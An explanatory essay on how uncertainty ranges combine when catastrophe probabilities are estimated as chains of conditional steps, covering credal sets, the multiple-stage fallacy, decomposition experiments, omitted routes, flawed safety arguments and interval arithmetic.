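# How uncertainty ranges combine in multi-step estimates of catastrophe probability

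## Chained risk estimates and what a range on a step means

A chained estimate is a probability obtained by splitting an event into steps and multiplying the probability of the first step by the probability of each later step, given that all the earlier ones have happened. Engineers use the method for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, and analysts have applied it to catastrophes that have no track record, including nuclear war, pandemics from engineered pathogens and loss of human control over AI. The method is attractive because people often know something about the steps when they know almost nothing about the whole. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, but there was already evidence about the first two of the four steps that led to the crash that month. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, points out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the fleet's tyres had been failing at ten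 to a hundred times the rate of those on subsonic airliners, and that more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank.

Analysts can seldom assign a single figure to a step, and many give a low and a high value instead. What they mean by this range varies a good deal, and a reader cannot tell from the multiplication which meaning they intended.

### The chain rule

For three events A, B and C, the rule behind every chained estimate is

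P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 20% chance that her evening train runs late, a 50% chance that she misses her connection if it does, and a 40% chance that no later train leaves if she misses it. The chance that all three happen is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 4%. Multiplying gives the exact answer even though the events are dependent, because each probability already assumes that the earlier events have happened.

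The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, which gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Applying the definition again, with "A and B" as one event and C as the other, gives the three-step rule, and further steps can be added the same way. Tsun adds in *Independence*, a chapter of teaching notes on probability for computing, that the events may come in any order, provided that each is conditional on all those before it. Independence is only the special case in which P(B given A) equals P(B), meaning that A happening leaves the probability of B unchanged.

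Multiplying the unconditional probabilities of steps that depend on each other gives the wrong answer. In the University of Washington's *Independence + Chain Rule* (2026), a lecture for computing students, a die roll selects either a fair coin or one that lands heads 85% of the time, and someone flips the selected coin twice. Each flip has a 0.675 probability of heads, and multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.456. The true probability of two heads is 0.486, because heads on the first flip makes it more likely that the biased coin was selected. The correct second factor is therefore about 0.72. An analyst makes the same mistake by estimating the probability of step four on its own and using it in place of the probability of step four given steps one to three.

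### Four things that "0.3 to 0.7" can mean

Suppose one step of an estimate has the range 0.3 to 0.7. The analyst may mean that the evidence rules out values outside this range and does not favour any value within it. A range in this strict sense gives a lower and an upper value for a probability but does not indicate which values between them are likelier. Such a range can still mean two things. There may be one correct probability that the analyst does not know, or there may be no single correct value, in which case the range fully describes her opinion. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley both took care to distinguish these meanings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014).

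The same range can also come from counting past crises. If 12 of 24 comparable crises went on to the next stage, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying frequency runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. Intervals calculated this way contain the true frequency in about 95 of every 100 samples. The method assumes that a stable frequency exists and that the next crisis will resemble the 24, which are strong assumptions for geopolitical events.

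A range of 0.3 to 0.7 on a step can also be the spread of answers from ten specialists. Each specialist may have been sure of their own answer. The range shows how much they disagreed, and a more varied panel would probably have produced a wider one.

Lastly, the analyst may hold a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over the values of the step probability, and report its middle 90%. She then gives a 5% chance to values below 0.3 and 5% to values above 0.7, and she usually thinks values near the centre are more likely than those near the edges. Unlike the strict range, this distribution has a mean, which is all she needs for a question about a single step.

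One chain can mix these meanings without anyone noticing. Hellman's *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012) splits a war that starts over Cuba into an initiating event, a crisis, the first use of a nuclear weapon and full-scale war. Hellman bases the first step on counting, using a study of fifty years of deterrence, but the evidence for the later steps is judgement. President Kennedy later put the odds of war in the 1962 missile crisis at between one in three and even. Hellman suggests a chance of about 25% that a Soviet submarine would have fired its nuclear torpedo during that crisis, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. He acknowledges that nobody can give such events a precise probability, and he defends estimates that are good only to one or two orders of magnitude. But a reader who saw only the final numbers could not tell which came from counting and which from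 judgement.

Multiplying ranges that mean different things makes the ends of the result hard to interpret. Suppose three steps are all marked 0.3 to 0.7, but the first range is a confidence interval, the second is the spread of a panel's answers and the third is strict. The product of the three low ends is not a floor under the probability, because the confidence interval will sometimes miss the true frequency. It is not a fifth percentile either, because the panel's spread and the strict range don't specify distributions. An analyst can fix this only by converting the ranges to one meaning before multiplying and stating what each conversion assumes. For example, treating the panel's lowest and highest answers as strict limits assumes that no reasonable value lies outside them.

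### Credal sets

The theory of imprecise probability, which Walley's 1991 book did much to shape, makes the strict reading exact. It replaces a single probability distribution with a credal set, which contains every distribution that someone treats as admissible given the evidence. Couso and Miranda (2018), in *Introduction to imprecise probabilities*, define the lower probability of an event as the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability as the largest. The upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability that it does not happen, so upper probabilities can be calculated from lower ones, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the credal set to a committee whose members each have a complete and precise opinion. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are then the lowest and highest probabilities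 that any member gives it.

An exercise by Couso and Miranda shows how a credal set can arise without anyone stating a probability. Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that at least half the animals on his farm are pigs, that the rest are hens and cows, and that the cows do not outnumber the hens. If Alice picks an animal at random, the probability of a pig is between 0.5 and 1, of a hen between 0 and 0.5, and of a cow between 0 and 0.25. A farm with 60% pigs, 25% cows and 15% hens fits all three ranges, but the credal set excludes it because it has more cows than hens. Likewise, a list of ranges for the steps in a chain does not determine which combinations of values are admissible.

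The two ends of a range can also represent betting prices. Enrique Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* follows Walley in treating the lower probability as the highest price a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability as the lowest price at which she would sell one. With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, she buys below 30 cents and sells above 70 cents. In between, she may do neither. Miranda gives two reasons for such a gap. She may have no preference between the two sides of the bet, because she lacks information or her information conflicts, or she may have a definite view that she cannot work out precisely.

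### For and against

The main argument for ranges is that they can show how much evidence supports a probability. Suppose one coin has come up heads about half the time in a hundred tosses, and another has never been tossed. Someone who must give a single probability of heads will probably say 0.5 for both, which hides the difference in evidence. With credal sets, the tested coin gets 0.5 and the untested one gets a range that can be as wide as 0 to 1. Many philosophers think that when evidence is this scant, a precise number is unreasonable, however powerful the mind that gives it. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, states their case well before he attacks it. In one of his examples, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag, and nothing in the evidence supports 54% over 18% or 91% as the probability that toothpaste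 comes next. He also gives more serious examples, including a nuclear attack on an American city this century.

People's betting behaviour is a further argument for credal sets. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If they are maximising expected winnings, the first choice implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse, so no single distribution fits both. A credal set in which the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 can account for both choices if people are averse to unknown odds. This support is weaker than it looks, because it concerns what people do, and some economists suspect that the subjects are merely wary of anyone who offers them a bet.

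Levi argues for keeping a set of distributions when experts disagree, and his reason applies directly to chained estimates. Suppose two experts both regard two steps as independent, but one gives each step a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their distributions yields 1/2 for each step but 5/18 for both together, rather than the 1/4 that independence requires. The average introduces a dependence that both experts deny, and keeping the two distributions as a set avoids this.

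Defenders of single numbers reply that both coins may stand at 0.5 today, but a run of heads will move the number for the untested coin much further, so the difference in evidence does affect the estimates. That is true, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it gives no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin now. The width of a range is also an imperfect measure of how much evidence there is. If one witness says a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness says it favours tails, there is plenty of testimony but the range is still wide. A wide range on one step of a catastrophe estimate may likewise reflect disagreement among well-informed people.

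Elga's own objection is about action. He imagines two bets on a proposition H, offered one right after the other to a person who knows that both are coming and whose opinion of H will not change. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it is foolish to refuse both, whatever one thinks of H. Someone with a single probability never refuses both, because Bet A is attractive below 0.6 and Bet B above 0.4. For someone whose range is 0.3 to 0.7 (Elga uses 0.1 to 0.8), neither bet is clearly good or clearly bad. Refusing each one seems permissible, so refusing both and missing a sure $5 seems permissible too. She could avoid this by always betting as if the midpoint of her range were her probability, but then she might as well have a single probability.

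Some philosophers, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, have found a decision rule for credal sets that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga has since acknowledged this in a correction. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, hold instead that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong. The dispute matters less for risk estimates because Elga's claim is about perfectly rational agents, and he concedes that rules for betting with ranges may still suit people who fall short of that. He also allows that the same evidence may permit several different precise probabilities. So even on his view, an analyst can honestly report the lowest and highest probabilities that a reasonable person might hold.

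### Why both ends matter, and a running example

A single best guess may be enough for someone who maximises expected utility, but not for someone who follows maxmin expected utility, a rule from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989). Under this rule, she chooses the act whose lowest expected utility across the credal set is highest. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, a safeguard costing 10 would prevent it for certain, and its probability lies between 0.02 and 0.3. Doing nothing has an expected cost of between 2 and 30, so the rule selects the safeguard, which always costs 10. A best guess of 0.05 would have selected doing nothing. The worst case for doing nothing is at the upper end of the range, but for an act that pays off only if the event happens, such as betting on it, the worst case is at the lower end. The rule also rejects each of Elga's bets when they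 are offered singly, because each has a worst-case expected loss of $2.50.

The running example is a catastrophe that requires six steps. The first has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does each later step, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The ranges are strict, and the numbers are illustrative. They would suit an analyst who thinks each step might well happen and might well not, and who can rule out only that a step is nearly certain or far-fetched. Multiplying the six low values gives the lower end of the range for the product, and multiplying the six high values gives the upper end, provided that the credal set admits all six low values together and all six high values together. The six ranges alone do not guarantee that.

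## Splitting a catastrophe into steps that can be multiplied

### Building the chain

Suppose an analyst wants the probability that a city loses its drinking water for a month at some point before 2040. She first defines the end state, including a duration and a date, because with a vaguer one, such as "a water crisis", she might picture a mild event when judging the early steps and a severe one when judging the last. Then she lists what would have to happen, in order: a drought lasts two years, the reservoir falls below the intake pipes, and an emergency pipeline from the next valley cannot make up the shortfall. This order makes it easier to imagine the situation at each step.

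Next she states each step as conditional on all the earlier ones. "The pipeline cannot make up the shortfall" becomes "the pipeline cannot make up the shortfall, given a two-year drought that has emptied the reservoir". In an ordinary year the pipeline could probably make up the shortfall. But a drought long enough to empty this reservoir has probably lowered the one in the next valley too, so the conditional probability of failure is much higher.

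She also checks that no step already follows from the others. If she had added "the city's main source stops" after "the reservoir falls below the intake", that step would have a probability of 1. Giving it 0.8 because it sounds uncertain would wrongly cut the total by a fifth. Finally, she checks whether the city could lose its water even if one of the steps didn't happen. A chemical spill might close the waterworks in a wet year, so her chain covers only part of the risk.

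Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) splits the catastrophe into premises whose probabilities can be multiplied. He sets a deadline of 2070 for the whole argument and makes each premise conditional on the ones before it. He still doubts that his premises are precise enough for a prediction market, and he warns that very precise wording can exclude scenarios that belong in the estimate.

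### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to survive, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention, and gave him about a 50% chance at each. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets had Trump at 74%. In a 2016 post, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky treats this as an example of a general error and advises against the method altogether.

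Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people supply unconditional probabilities where the rule needs conditional ones. He suspects that Silver pictured the candidate of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, instead of a candidate who had just won a string of primaries. He adds that knowing the rule is not enough, because people change their minds much less after imagining a success than after seeing one.

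Suppose a political system is equally likely to be fragile or robust. If it is fragile, each of six steps towards its collapse has a probability of 0.8, and if it is robust, each has a probability of 0.2. Judged on its own, every step has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But each step that happens is evidence that the system is fragile, which makes the next step more likely. The correct conditional probabilities are 0.5, 0.68, 0.76, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.80, and their product is 13%. An estimate that ignores the evidence from earlier steps is therefore too low by a factor of about eight.

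Yudkowsky also objects that people prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale. If an event with a 50% chance is split into six equally likely steps, each step needs a probability of about 0.89, and people who have read about overconfidence hesitate to give numbers that high. If they give 0.7 instead, the total falls to 12%. A sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by adding steps. The running example, with 0.3 to 0.7 on all six steps, may have the same problem. For each step, its analyst should ask whether she has evidence against 0.9 or is just reluctant to go that high.

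His remaining objection is that analysts overlook ways of reaching the end state that don't require all the listed steps. He does not think this did much harm in Silver's case. A wiki article on the *multiple stage fallacy* disagrees slightly, because Trump collected so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight in the sixth. The fifth step nearly implied the sixth, so 50% was far too low for the sixth.

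Silver's case is weaker evidence than it first appears. According to the wiki article, a low probability may have been reasonable in August 2015, and one surprising outcome cannot refute a 2% forecast. Replacing Silver's combined 25% for the last two stages with the market's 74%, and leaving the first four at 50% each, raises the total only from 1.6% to 4.6%. Most of any error must therefore be in the first four stages, and the March prices don't show what probabilities those stages should have had.

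Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote had explained. He could see only one serious route to revival, and he gave the main alternative, physical repair of the frozen body, less than 0.1%. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had set his threshold for signing up before building the model. He admitted one fault, which was that his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that together they gave a 75% chance of failing for unnamed reasons. He also accepted that it is hard to fully imagine each step succeeding, and he took that as a reason to trust such predictions less.

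Kaufman's evidence for splitting an estimate into steps comes from business, where firms predict how many website visitors will become customers by estimating the share who get through each stage. He reports that this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. Those firms can count how many people pass each stage, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has never happened. Commenting on one of Kaufman's Facebook posts, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the tournament's best forecasters split questions this way all the time. Tournament forecasting is closer to estimating catastrophe risk than predicting website sales is, but this is one person's memory, and the questions were mostly about the near future.

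Carlsmith instead replies that compressing an argument into very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to go right or wrong for it to be true. A bias in one method does not show that another method is better, and some events do depend on many conditions. An analyst who refuses to list the steps still has to judge whether they will all happen, but does so without seeing them.

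To test whether the number of premises was affecting his answer, Carlsmith restated his six-premise argument with three: the relevant AI systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is about 5%, the same as with six. He also wrote versions that calculate the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The short one adds 35% (the systems are not feasible), 65% × 65% (they are feasible, but safe ones are not much harder to build), and 65% × 35% × 80% (safe ones are much harder to build, but the unsafe ones do not cause a catastrophe), for a total of about 95%.

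Carlsmith chose the numbers to be consistent across versions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. He says the exercise does little to remove bias, since he was used to thinking in six premises. Giving the long and short versions to different people would be more informative. If the short version produced much higher answers, the number of steps would be affecting the result, although the comparison would not show which answers were better.

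### Experiments on splitting

Psychologists have studied two kinds of splitting, and only one resembles a chained estimate. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) examines the other kind, in which a description lists the different ways an event can come about. People gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. In another experiment, each person estimated the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of that person's telephone number. The average estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%. Physicians judging a hypothetical emergency patient showed the same pattern.

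Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking an event, or listing the separate ways it could happen, raises its judged probability, while unpacking its alternative lowers it. Their result does not apply directly to a chain, which lists things that must all happen. But each step is also a point where the catastrophe could fail to happen, so a six-step chain shows an analyst six ways it could be avoided. If the effect extends to this case, a chain would lower her estimate and a list of separate routes to catastrophe would raise it. This would help explain why people who reason with chains and people who reason with lists of routes can disagree so widely.

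The effect is not uniform, though. Support theory implies that the judged probabilities of two exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true, add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. And when two descriptions of the same event lead to different estimates, the difference doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

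Experiments on quantities can answer that, because the estimates can be compared with a correct value. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, concluded that splitting a quantity into factors usually improves estimates and seldom harms them. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected it to help only when the quantity was very large and people were very unsure of it. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating factors that were then multiplied. They collected 1,078 estimates across ten problems and measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value or the reverse, whichever is larger.

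Splitting helped on five of the six problems with large quantities. The typical estimate of yearly car accidents in the United States was wrong by a factor of 93 when people answered directly and by a factor of less than 2 when they estimated the parts. Across the six problems, the median error ratio fell from about 27 to about 8, a threefold improvement. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain as about twentyfold because they subtracted one error ratio from the other.

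Splitting made the estimates worse on three of the four problems with small quantities. The median error ratio rose from about 3 to about 10, largely because of one problem, the number of Argentines who emigrate to the United States each year. Direct answers to it were wrong by a factor of 5 and split answers by a factor of 47. People were as uncertain about each part as about the whole, and their errors on the parts were not independent, so multiplying compounded them. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of two factors that are each 20% too high, which make the product 44% too high.

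None of the ten problems asked for a probability, but a catastrophe probability resembles the quantities on which splitting helped, since it is extreme and people have little feel for it. MacGregor and Armstrong note that very small numbers could count as extreme too. But their results also suggest that splitting is worth doing if the analyst knows more about the steps than about the whole, which she can check before she starts. If she knows as little about each step as about the whole, a longer chain gives her more places to be wrong, and if the same optimism or pessimism affects every step, the errors will not cancel.

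### Routes outside the chain

The product of a chain is the probability that the catastrophe happens by the listed route. To get the total, the analyst has to add the probability that it happens some other way. If A is a step and C the catastrophe, then

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A).

In the city example, let A be the two-year drought and C the loss of drinking water for a month. The analyst puts the probability of the drought between 0.1 and 0.2. She puts the probability of losing the water between 0.1 and 0.5 if the drought happens, and between 0 and 0.05 if it doesn't, to allow for spills, burst mains and sabotage. The probability of the drought happening and the city losing its water is therefore between 0.1 × 0.1 and 0.2 × 0.5, or 1% to 10%.

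For the lower end of the total, she sets the probability of catastrophe without drought to zero, which leaves 1%. For the upper end, she adds 0.8 × 0.05 to the 10% and gets 14%. She must use 0.8 here because a drought probability of 0.2 leaves 0.8 for no drought. Combining the highest value of P(A), 0.2, with the highest value of P(not A), 0.9, would give 14.5%, but the two probabilities must sum to 1. Because drought makes the catastrophe more likely at every allowed value, the total is lowest when P(A) is lowest and highest when P(A) is highest.

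The omitted routes add only four points to the chain's 10%, but they can account for most of the risk at the low end of the ranges. If the drought has a probability of 0.1 and leads to the loss of water only one time in ten, the chain gives 1%. A 5% chance of losing the water without a drought adds 4.5 points, which brings the total to 5.5%.

Long chains make this worse, because it becomes very likely that at least one step fails. Suppose that six steps each have a conditional probability of 0.5 and the sixth is the catastrophe. The probability of completing all six is 1.6%. If the catastrophe also has a 1% chance of happening when any of the first five steps fails, that adds almost 1 percentage point. The running example avoids this problem only by assuming that the catastrophe requires all six steps. Carlsmith cannot assume this about the world, and he calls his estimate a lower bound.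 For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that his second premise describes. He would add "a percentage point or two" to his 5% for such cases, though he calls this adjustment unprincipled.

An entry for "any other route" is better than nothing, but people tend to give it too little weight. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, explain that people judging one possibility lump all its rivals together, which makes the rivals seem less well supported. Naming several of the omitted routes can correct this, but may push the estimate too high. Kaufman gives the example of someone who puts a 50% chance on war, 50% on war with Russia and 50% on war with China. Those figures are consistent only if the two wars always happen together. The probabilities of separate routes can be added only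 if no two routes can happen together. Otherwise the overlap must be subtracted.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

The same formula applies to the possibility that the analyst's reasoning is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, let A stand for "the argument is sound" and X for the catastrophe, so that

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

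"Probing the Improbable" points out that a safety report supplies only P(X given A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose a report puts that probability at one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, so it makes up almost all of the total risk.

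The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand for most published work. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all papers faced the scrutiny that those in leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of a sample of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and transcription. Readers can also miss errors. MacGregor and Armstrong admit in a footnote that the 1975 paper on decomposition printed 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and that later papers cited the number without question.

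Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating, which was a failure of theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. An argument is sound only if it avoids all three failures, so its reliability is itself a chained estimate. It is the probability that the theory is adequate, times the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, times the probability that the calculations are right.

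Their main case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One analysis bounded the risk from the collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, at 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about thirty steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of a modelling or calculation error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The bound would then hold only if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, were below about one in a million. The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural cosmic-ray collisions, and observers will find that their own planet has survived however dangerous such collisions are. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected bound was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument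 need not mean that the danger was real.

Lowering a published estimate makes little difference once the chance of an error in the argument is larger than the estimate itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had worked on the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. No human argument is that reliable, so nearly all of the probability we should assign to the disaster comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

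The size of that term depends on P(X given not A), which nobody knows how to estimate well. Ord and colleagues calculate that, with a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a one in ten thousand chance that the safety argument is flawed, the collider is acceptable only if its chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw is below 0.15%. They think it overconfident to assume this without further argument. A defender of the collider can answer that a failed proof of safety is not evidence of danger, so the chance of disaster should return to whatever it was before anyone offered the proof. If that was already tiny, the term is tiny too. That seems right, but the earlier probability then needs its own justification.

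Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument could just as well lower a middling risk estimate as raise it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative value is higher. They also accept that their own reasoning may be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that the report's one-in-a-billion figure is right, a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million puts the overall probability at about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

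Correcting for a possible flaw in the chain matters most when the product is very small. If a chain gives 10%, a small chance of a flaw will hardly change it. But suppose a ten-step chain gives one in a million, and the analyst thinks there is a 1% to 20% chance that its structure is wrong, in which case the catastrophe has a probability of between 0 and 1%. The total then ranges from about one in a million to about 0.2%, two thousand times as high. Estimating the ten steps more carefully would not lower the upper end, because it comes from the possibility that they are the wrong steps.

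A second argument can lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. The 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate. It also argued that if they did not evaporate, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, because otherwise black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth. Current physics suggests that black holes that do not evaporate could not lose their charge quickly. Finally, it argued that stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are very dense, long before those stars reached the ages astronomers observe. Each argument has weak points, but a disaster would require all three to fail.

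## Multiplying the ranges and seeing how wide the result gets

### The product rule

Suppose a chain has two steps. The first has a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and the second, given the first, has a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Lowering either probability lowers the product, so the product is smallest when both are at their lower ends (0.12) and largest when both are at their upper ends (0.45). In general, if step i has a range from a_i to b_i, then

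a_1 × a_2 × … × a_n ≤ P(all n steps happen) ≤ b_1 × b_2 × … × b_n.

To prove the left-hand side, we take any admissible step probabilities and replace them one at a time with their lower ends. No replacement can raise the product, because the other factors are never negative, and after n replacements only the lower ends remain. The same argument with upper ends proves the right-hand side.

The product can reach both ends of its range because step probabilities that are conditional on the earlier steps can take any combination of values between 0 and 1. For example, any six such values could be the chances of heads for six weighted coins, where each coin after the first is tossed only if the one before it landed heads. The six values are then the step probabilities of a consistent distribution. By contrast, the shares of pigs, hens and cows on a farm must add up to 1, so each share limits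 the others.

The analyst still has to decide whether, on her evidence, the probability of one step limits the probabilities another can take. If it does not, her credal set contains every combination of the admissible step probabilities. Such a set is called rectangular because with two steps it forms a rectangle on a graph. If her evidence rules out the combination of all the low values, or of all the high values, the true range may be narrower than the one the rule gives.

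For the running example, the lower end is 0.3⁶, or 0.073%, and the upper end is 0.7⁶, or 11.8%. Using 0.5 for every step gives 1.6%. The upper end is about 7.5 times that, and the lower end is about 1/21 of it, even though each step's range is symmetrical around 0.5.

### Where the rule comes from and where it fails

Multiplying ranges is part of interval analysis, which the mathematician Ramon Moore developed to track errors in computer calculations. Netlib's bibliography of his work begins with a 1959 report on that problem for the aircraft company Lockheed. When ranges can include negative numbers, multiplying two of them requires calculating all four products of their ends and keeping the smallest and largest. Probabilities are never negative, so it is enough to multiply the two low ends together and the two high ends together.

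Engineers use the same arithmetic on fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of component failures make a system fail. *Uncertainty handling in quantitative BDD-based fault-tree analysis by interval computation* (Jacob, Dubois and Cardoso, 2011) shows that this arithmetic gives the exact range when each probability appears only once in the formula. If two independent events have probabilities of 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.6, the probability that both happen is between 0.12 and 0.48.

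The arithmetic overstates the range when a probability appears more than once. For the same two events, the probability that either both happen or neither does is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Calculating each part separately and adding the ends gives 0.2 to 0.9, but the upper end requires a to be 0.8 in the first part and 0.3 in the second. Jacob and colleagues try each of the four combinations of end values and get 0.44 to 0.56. This works because the probability is a straight-line function of a when b is fixed, and of b when a is fixed, so its lowest and highest values occur at the ends of the ranges. In their model of an aircraft's rudder controls, calculating the parts separately put the probability of losing the rudder between 0.53% and 3.57%, and the exact calculation put it between 0.68% and 2.75%.

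In a simple chain, each step's probability appears only once, so multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives the exact range. When the analyst adds other routes to the catastrophe, the same probability can appear more than once, and combining the ends may no longer be exact. In the city water example, the calculation used both the probability of drought and 1 minus that probability, so carelessly combining the ends gave 14.5% instead of 14%.

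Many larger models need only two calculations to find the range. In a fault tree built from "and" and "or" connections, making one component more likely to fail can never make the system less likely to fail. Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fuzzy Fault Trees* that one run with all the lower ends and one with all the upper ends therefore give the exact range, even when a component appears in several branches. They tested the method on 125 randomly generated trees with an average of 239 nodes. They gave each component ten nested ranges instead of one, and the resulting twenty runs per tree generally took less than three seconds in total. They assume that component failures are independent, which a chained estimate does not require.

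Fertig and Breese (2013), in *Interval Influence Diagrams*, extend the approach to networks of linked probabilities and store only lower bounds. This loses no information for a step that either happens or doesn't, because the upper bound on one outcome is one minus the lower bound on the other. Fertig and Breese report that the calculation takes about as much storage and computing as one with single numbers, so analysts have little practical reason to leave the ranges out.

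### Ratio width and absolute width

The ratio width of a range is its upper end divided by its lower end. For one step of the running example it is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Ratio widths multiply along a chain, because

(b_1 × b_2 × … × b_n) / (a_1 × a_2 × … × a_n) = (b_1/a_1) × (b_2/a_2) × … × (b_n/a_n).

After six steps, the top of the range is therefore 2.33⁶, or about 161, times the bottom. Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add, so each step widens the range by 0.37 of an order of magnitude (a factor of ten), and all six widen it by 2.2. The spread grows more slowly if the analyst puts distributions on the steps and treats their errors as unrelated, but with strict ranges she has no grounds for assuming that a high value on one step will offset a low value on another.

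Small errors build up in the same way. Ferdous, Khan and colleagues (2011), in *Fault and Event Tree Analyses for Process Systems Risk Analysis*, examined a fault tree for a chemical reactor that overheats only if its cooling and its protective system both fail. When they lowered every input by 10%, the result fell by about 19%, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. If every step in a six-step chain were 10% too low, the result would be 47% too low.

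Absolute width, the upper end minus the lower end in percentage points, behaves quite differently. The table adds the steps of the running example one at a time.

| Steps | Lower end | Upper end | Ratio width | Absolute width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 2.3 | 40 |
| 2 | 9% | 49% | 5.4 | 40 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 34.3% | 12.7 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 0.81% | 24.0% | 29.6 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 16.8% | 69 | 16.6 |
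| 6 | 0.073% | 11.8% | 161 | 11.7 |

The last column follows from a formula in Ratschek and Rokne's *Formulas for the width of interval products*. For two ranges of positive numbers, the absolute width of the product is the midpoint of the first times the width of the second, plus the midpoint of the second times the width of the first. Multiplying by another step with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 therefore halves the current width and adds 0.4 times the current midpoint. At the second step, halving leaves 20 percentage points and the addition is also 20, so the width stays at 40. After that, the midpoint is lower, so the addition is smaller than the width lost by halving.

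The final range is narrower in percentage points than the range of any single step, but the analyst has not become more certain. The range is narrower because the product is closer to zero, where a range has less room to be wide.

Six steps that each range from 0.5 to 1 show the opposite pattern. Their product lies between 1.6% and 100%. Its ratio width is 64, less than half that of the running example, but its absolute width is 98 points. An analyst with these ranges has ruled out very little, since the catastrophe could be certain or quite unlikely.

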